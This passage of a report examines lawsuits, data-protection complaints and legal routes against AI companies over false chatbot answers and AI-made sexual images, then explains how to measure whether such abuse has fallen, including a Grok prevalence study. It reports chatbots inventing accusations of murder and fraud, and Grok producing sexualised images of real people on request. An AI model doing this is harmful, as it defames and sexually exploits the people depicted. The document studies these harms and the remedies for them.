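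Disclaimers helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters, and Google relies on them against both Keene and Starbuck. In both Google cases, the judge wanted evidence about which warnings users had seen. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should count for less when customers believed the answer and cancelled contracts, as Wolf River alleges its customers did.

A person who finds a false answer should complain to the AI company in writing before suing. The complaint should include the question, the full answer, the date and a screenshot, and explicitly ask for a retraction.

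### Orders and data rights in Europe

Two German publishers got a court order much faster than any of these American claimants. Google's AI Overviews had linked the publishers to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reports that a Munich court prohibited Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The ruling came about four months after the search that revealed the problem.

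German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the Munich court held Google directly liable instead. The court reasoned that an AI overview composes new assertions, some of them found in none of the cited pages, and that users can navigate the web without it. The court also refused to make users responsible for checking the answer. The order is interim, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the wider issue first, in a similar case from Hamm.

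Europeans can also use data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand correction. To get a correction, a person has to show that the company is processing inaccurate data about them, but not that anyone else read it or that they lost money. Compensation requires proof of harm, which can include distress.

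Seeking correction or compensation from the AI company suits people who discover a falsehood by asking a chatbot about themselves. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf. Its earlier complaint, in 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block certain prompts. The article also reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen, which noyb attributed to its new ability to search the web.

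The complaints therefore raise the unsettled question of whether the right to correction covers only a model's answers or also what the model has learned. A filter or a web search may be enough to correct the answers, but if the right also covers what the model has learned, the company might have to retrain it even after the false answer has disappeared.

Regulators have been slow to decide cases against AI companies. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026. That fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT, and other national cases may have moved to Ireland after OpenAI set up a company there. Informal pressure achieved more. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI had added a privacy notice and a way for people to opt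 out of having their data used for training, which may help many people but doesn't compensate anyone.

### Claims over sexual images

Defamation law is poorly suited to AI-generated non-consensual intimate images because they cause harm even when viewers know they are fake. Victims rely more on privacy law, rights over their likeness, and product liability law, which covers defective products.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her that Grok had made, claiming that the product was unsafe by design. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. The classmate would not face that obstacle if she had never opened an account. The Wyoming girl's suit also alleges that xAI failed to report the generated images.

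Plaintiffs in such cases must link the image to Grok and show that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. The restrictions X introduced in January 2026 suggest that safeguards were possible. American evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, but plaintiffs may use it to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that.

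Fault is easier to show against the maker of a nudify tool because undressing people is the product's purpose, but finding the maker and collecting money are harder. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the maker of one such tool, ClothOff. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands. The Pennsylvania families who sued their daughters' school could not name the AI companies they were suing.

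A 2022 federal statute lets people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without consent, for $150,000 or their actual losses, plus legal fees. It is uncertain whether the statute covers AI fakes. The proposed DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would cover them explicitly. It would also allow suits against people who make a fake intending to share it, and would raise the amount to $250,000 when the conduct is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The bill requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly, which would be easier to show for the student than for a company whose general-purpose AI processed his request automatically.

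The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests, and Minnesota's nudification ban, which does let them sue, is suspended.

### Does platform immunity cover what an AI writes?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A hosting platform is therefore usually immune from a damages claim over a picture a user uploaded. For a service that generates content with AI, the dispute is over whether it is passing on other people's information or creating its own.

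The argument for Section 230 immunity is that users write the prompts and third parties wrote the training data, so the AI only processes what others supply, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. The counterargument is that the company's system chooses the words. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

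The second view is more convincing when the AI adds the harmful part itself. When a search engine links to a false article, the falsehood comes from the article. A faithful AI summary of that article is a harder case, but an accusation that appears in no source can only have come from the service. Sergii Grybniak's claims against Google and X fall between a faithful summary and an invented accusation. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains, a court had found that he broke securities registration rules. The sources also contained an accusation of fraud, but AI outputs allegedly stated that the court had found him liable for it.

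With images, a service can argue that the user supplied the photograph and asked for the nudity. But the service may still count as a creator, because the definition allows two parties to create the same content and the service generated the naked body. X could also argue that Grok's pictures came from a different company, xAI.

Courts have given little direct guidance. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses a ruling in a case about advertisements. The court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content, but it ruled before any factual findings, and its decision does not bind other courts. In Starbuck's case, Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and it assumed for that motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

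### Whom to pursue

| | The user | The generating service | The hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | Who made or shared the output, and lack of consent or, for a false statement, fault | That its system made the output; fault or a defective design; harm | For removal, a valid request; for damages, a reason Section 230 doesn't apply |
| Cost | Moderate if the user is known, higher if a court must order a company to identify them | High, with expert witnesses and disputes over internal records | Requesting removal is usually free; a lawsuit is expensive |
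| Time | Months to years | Nine months to the first major ruling in Starbuck v. Google; about two years to judgment in Walters | Up to 48 hours for NCII under the Take It Down Act; years for a lawsuit |
| Likely remedy | An order to delete the material and stop; damages if the user can pay | A changed answer or a settlement | Removal, rarely money |

These routes can complement one another. The classmate could ask the platform to remove the picture, then sue the student, whose account records may show which tool made it. Suing the service makes most sense when many people have the same complaint and can share the cost, or when one claimant has large, documented losses. OpenAI used at least six lawyers from three firms against Walters, although he wasn't seeking actual damages.

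When an AI service gives a false answer about someone in a private chat, the service is usually the only party that person can pursue. If someone copies the answer into a public post, the person it names can also sue the poster, who can't claim Section 230 protection for a statement they wrote themselves.

### How often anyone gets a correction or money

Nobody appears to have measured how often people get corrections or compensation from AI companies. By Volokh's count, people and businesses had filed only nine libel claims over AI output in US courts by June 2026. According to The Verge, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of November 2025. Starbuck's settlement with Meta is a poor guide to what others can expect, because few claimants have his large political following or get a job from the defendant, as he did.

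Some people get a correction without a court judgment. Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender, then withdrew the lawsuit in July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). Search Engine Journal found that the false summary no longer appeared. These facts don't show whether Google paid him or whether his complaint caused the summary to disappear.

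The evidence on compensation from AI companies for synthetic NCII also consists of individual lawsuits, most of them unresolved. People who complained privately and got nothing are unlikely to appear in court records or the press. AI companies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many correction requests they receive, how many they accept, and how often the same falsehood returns when staff ask the model again a month later.

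## Measuring whether abuse has fallen

A lawsuit can show what happened to one person, but judging whether a filter, a law or a shutdown has made abuse rarer requires measuring how common the abuse is. Most published figures do not measure this.

### How removals can double while abuse rises or falls

Companies usually count their own work, such as the reports they receive, the posts they remove, the accounts they ban and the requests they block. If a platform removed 2,000 abusive images last year and 4,000 this year, abuse could have either risen or fallen.

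| | Abusive images posted | Share removed | Images removed | Images left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| This year, if abuse doubled | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| This year, if abuse stayed level | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| This year, if abuse halved | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

A removal count can also rise because a company starts counting a new type of content. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, a total that included comments for the first time.

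The other counts have similar problems. Making the reporting form easier to use brings in more reports. One user who tries ten wordings of a forbidden request adds ten to the number of blocked requests, even if only the tenth nearly worked. A ban closes an account, but its owner may open another.

Prevalence, the share of all content or activity that is abusive, comes closer to what the public wants to know. It is more informative when reported with view counts, because one widely seen fake can do more damage than many that nobody opened. Victims also need to know how long relief takes and whether removed pictures reappear.

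The number of people targeted can differ greatly from the number of images. Conger and colleagues cite research that found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people on the MrDeepfakes site in 2023, or about 11 per person. If someone made 500 fake images of one woman one year and 50 the next, the image count would fall by 450 but the number of victims would not change.

### Estimating prevalence on Grok

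Fontana and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how common synthetic NCII is in a chatbot's public output. After X refused their request for data under a Digital Services Act (DSA) provision for researchers, they created ten accounts solely to collect data. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used these accounts to load Grok's public replies page at random times, retrieving about 20 recent conversations on each visit.

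This produced 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. The images in 1,436 of those were no longer available, which left 50,041 to analyse. Qwen3.5, an open-source AI model, used the text and images in each conversation to classify whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied.

The model answered yes to both questions for 2,643 conversations. One person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which the user wrote as though they were the person depicted lowers the figure to 2.94%. The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only whether those 57 are counted and is not a margin of error.

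To test the model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.73 for both questions (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mostly when images were missing, when they could not tell whether the person was real, or when they differed on what counts as intimate. The model caught about 98% of the cases that a majority of the three identified.

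That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because flagged conversations made up half of the test sample but only about 5% of the full data. If *q* is the share of conversations flagged, *p* the share of flagged conversations that are abusive and *m* the share of unflagged ones that are abusive, then prevalence is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

Here *q* is 5.3% and *p* is 57.7%, so the first term gives the published 3.05%. The only evidence for *m*, in the second term, is the 100 unflagged conversations in the test. The published rates imply that the model missed about one case among them. If 1% of all unflagged conversations were abusive, there would be about 470 more cases, and prevalence would rise to about 4%. One miss in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of 5%, which would put prevalence near 8%. Checking a few thousand unflagged conversations would narrow this range considerably but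 expose reviewers to more disturbing material. The researchers used a single reviewer for the final step to limit such exposure.

The missing images add to the uncertainty, since users or moderators may have deleted abusive pictures more often than harmless ones. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, the confirmed share would be 5.8%. The sampling method may also have shifted the result in either direction. Each visit returned about 20 conversations however busy the page was, so conversations from quiet hours were more likely to be included. The study leaves out everything people made privately on Grok's website and app.

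Abusive conversations appeared throughout the five weeks, making up a low single-digit percentage on most days and slightly more than 6% on the worst. A small group of users was responsible for much of the abuse. The 170 users with two or more confirmed cases accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active for 20.3%. Banning each of the 170 after their first confirmed case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, if none had returned to X. This is better evidence for acting on accounts than the one-hour sample from January, which did not include a percentage.

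### Why 3% is not a fall from 53%

This result and the 53% that AI Forensics reported for late December measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that abuse fell by more than nine tenths. The 53% comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which used a Google model to judge whether each image showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, regardless of what the user had asked for. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand.

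A man's request for Grok to brighten his own beach photograph would therefore count only towards the 53%, while a request to put a fully dressed politician in a sexual pose might count only towards the 3%.

Other early counts used different definitions. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives an hourly rate from the researcher Genevieve Oh. This rate shows the volume of such images but not their share of everything Grok made.

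| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images of anyone in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including anyone in swimwear | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million images |
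| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it | About 3% of 50,041 conversations |

The users had also changed, because X had limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers before the last of these periods. Fontana and colleagues collected no data from before the restrictions, so they cannot tell whether prevalence rose or fell. Someone who still has the December images and the posts that prompted them could find out by applying the same two questions to that material.

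### From 1,000 abusive posts to 86 that stay down

Prevalence describes how much abuse exists but not how many victims get relief. For a victim who depends on reporting, relief requires several steps, and posts drop out at each one. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive posts on a platform. The people depicted discover 40% of them and report 30% of those they discover. The platform removes 90% of the reported posts, and 80% of the removed posts do not reappear. The number that stay down is

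1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 86.

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a platform's removal rate can mislead. This platform could truthfully say it removes nine in ten reported posts, even though 914 of the 1,000 abusive posts stay up or come back.

| Change to one step | Posts that stay down |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| The platform removes every reported post | 96 |
| No removed post reappears | 108 |
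| Victims discover 80% of posts instead of 40% | 173 |
| Victims report 60% of the posts they discover instead of 30% | 173 |
| The platform finds and removes 20% of all posts before anyone reports them | 229 |

Improving removal helps little because only 12 reported posts were still up. Doubling discovery or reporting helps much more if the additional victims behave like the first ones. They may not, because people who already search for their pictures are probably also the most willing to report them.

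The last row assumes that the platform finds posts at random and that 80% of those it removes stay down. Having the platform find posts has the largest effect in the table because it skips the two steps that depend on victims. It also spares victims from having to search for the posts. But automated detection introduces its own errors. None of these figures accounts for whether a post was removed after an hour or after a month.

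### What different kinds of study can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with test posts | How a platform handles a known set of reports | How common abuse is |
| Before-and-after count | Whether a measured rate changed | What caused the change |
| Study with a comparison group | Whether the change was larger than on similar services | Whether the comparison was fair |
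| Survey | How many people know that someone has targeted them | Victims who don't know |
| Company report | How much the company did | How much abuse it missed |

In a 2024 audit, X removed all the pictures reported under copyright law and none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. This is strong evidence about how X handled those reports, but it doesn't measure how common abuse was on X, because the result would have been the same whether abuse was rare or widespread.

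A before-and-after count can detect a change, but it is hard to tell from the count what caused it. AI Forensics found that images of people in minimal attire on X fell steeply in January, when new safeguards, a paywall and hostile publicity all came within days of one another.

A comparison group helps to separate such causes. Suppose the abusive share of posts falls from 10% to 4% on a platform that adds a filter, and from 10% to 7% on a similar platform that doesn't. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves three percentage points that the filter may explain, instead of six. But if abusers move from the first platform to the second, they raise the comparison figure and make the filter look more effective than it is. The forum study of the MrDeepfakes closure used other pornographic subforums for comparison partly for this reason, but it could not measure abuse across the whole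 internet.

Companies could measure a new safeguard's effect more reliably by first switching it on for randomly chosen accounts and comparing them with the rest. Because the selection is random, publicity and shifts in fashion affect both groups alike. People remain exposed to abuse from the accounts without the safeguard, so the test should be short and stop early if the benefit is clear.

Surveys reach victims who never reported the abuse, but the period they ask about matters. Umbach and colleagues asked about abuse at any time since the respondent turned 18. Someone whose partner shared a photograph in 2015 would still answer yes in 2027, so the figure can hardly fall from one year to the next. A question about the past 12 months would measure change better.

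Survey estimates also depend on how questions are worded. In the same survey, 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, whereas an earlier paper by Umbach and others put the share reporting sexual deepfakes at 1.2%. Men reported altered images more often than women did (9.4% against 6.6%), although about 81% of the people depicted in the Grok cases appeared to be women. The populations and definitions differ, but Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to learn that someone has targeted them. If platforms began notifying victims, more people could report abuse in surveys even if the actual amount had fallen.

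Measuring a change in a rare harm also requires large samples. The survey covered at least 1,600 people in each country. If the share of people targeted in the past year fell from 2% to 1.5%, two surveys of that size would be too small to reliably distinguish the fall from chance, but two surveys of 16,000 people each would be large enough.

### What platforms disclose under European law

Company reports should be the most informative source, since platforms can see the reports they receive, views and repeat uploads. Very large platforms must publish their DSA risk assessments every year, along with outside auditors' reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the documents available by 1 December and notes that they do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

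In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treated this as a risk from content made elsewhere. That is a serious omission, because X's own chatbot had posted such images publicly. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It did not make clear how many AI-generated videos there were in total, so readers cannot tell what share it labelled.

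Companies sometimes have the missing figures. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the 2025 assessments of Snap and YouTube with internal documents from American lawsuits over harm to children. Its publisher, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, counted more than 40 references in Snap's assessment to Family Center, a parental-control tool, but Snap did not disclose how many families used it. According to a court filing by the plaintiffs, less than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users had enrolled, though the filing does not date the figure and the supporting exhibit is sealed. In an internal discussion, Snap staff described the original goal as "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". The lawsuits are not about synthetic NCII, but they are a good reason to ask companies for usage figures and results whenever they list a safeguard.

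*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 DSA audits and found that most auditors checked whether companies had documented a process for managing risk, not whether the process worked. Only FTI Consulting, X's auditor, gave negative opinions on the risk-management duties. X declined to follow its recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed industry guidance and gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was investigating.

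Audits are more useful when the duty is specific. KPMG found that 43% of the 2024–25 audit reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform decided about their notice and how they can challenge it. The finding covers all illegal content, but it matches what victims of NCII describe. In the 2026 round, FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

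Regulators have not yet identified which safeguards work best. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published a survey of platforms' safeguards in July but explicitly declined to call any of them "best" or even "good" practice. It intends to identify best practices in later editions, and to do so it will need evidence of how well the safeguards work as well as descriptions of them.

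The DSA creates one opportunity to record a baseline, because a platform must assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. The European Commission's inquiry into Grok also covers this duty.

### A minimum set of measures for a new intervention

Suppose a platform plans to block sexualised edits of real people. It should start measuring several weeks before the block takes effect, keep the same definitions afterwards and publish at least

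- the abusive share of a random sample of outputs, with people checking unflagged items as well as flagged ones;
- how many views the abusive items received and how many different people they depicted;
- the typical time from posting to removal and from report to removal, along with the time for the slowest tenth of cases;
- the share of removed images that reappear within 90 days;
- the same prevalence figure for a similar service or group of users without the block;
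- the amount of abuse on the routes that blocked users are likely to try next;
- the share of wrongful decisions in a random sample of blocked requests and removed posts, including those that nobody appealed.

The company can check whether abuse has moved from the platform to its separate app by counting abusive images on both. To check whether it has moved to rival tools and forums, outside researchers would have to repeat the same searches and samples there before and after the change, and they would still miss private use.

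A modest sample is enough for a useful estimate of how often decisions are wrong. If reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen blocks and find 20 mistakes, the error rate is about 2%, give or take roughly one percentage point. Snap's reversals on appeal include decisions that were correct at the time but that a later policy change made obsolete, which is another reason not to rely on appeals to measure errors.
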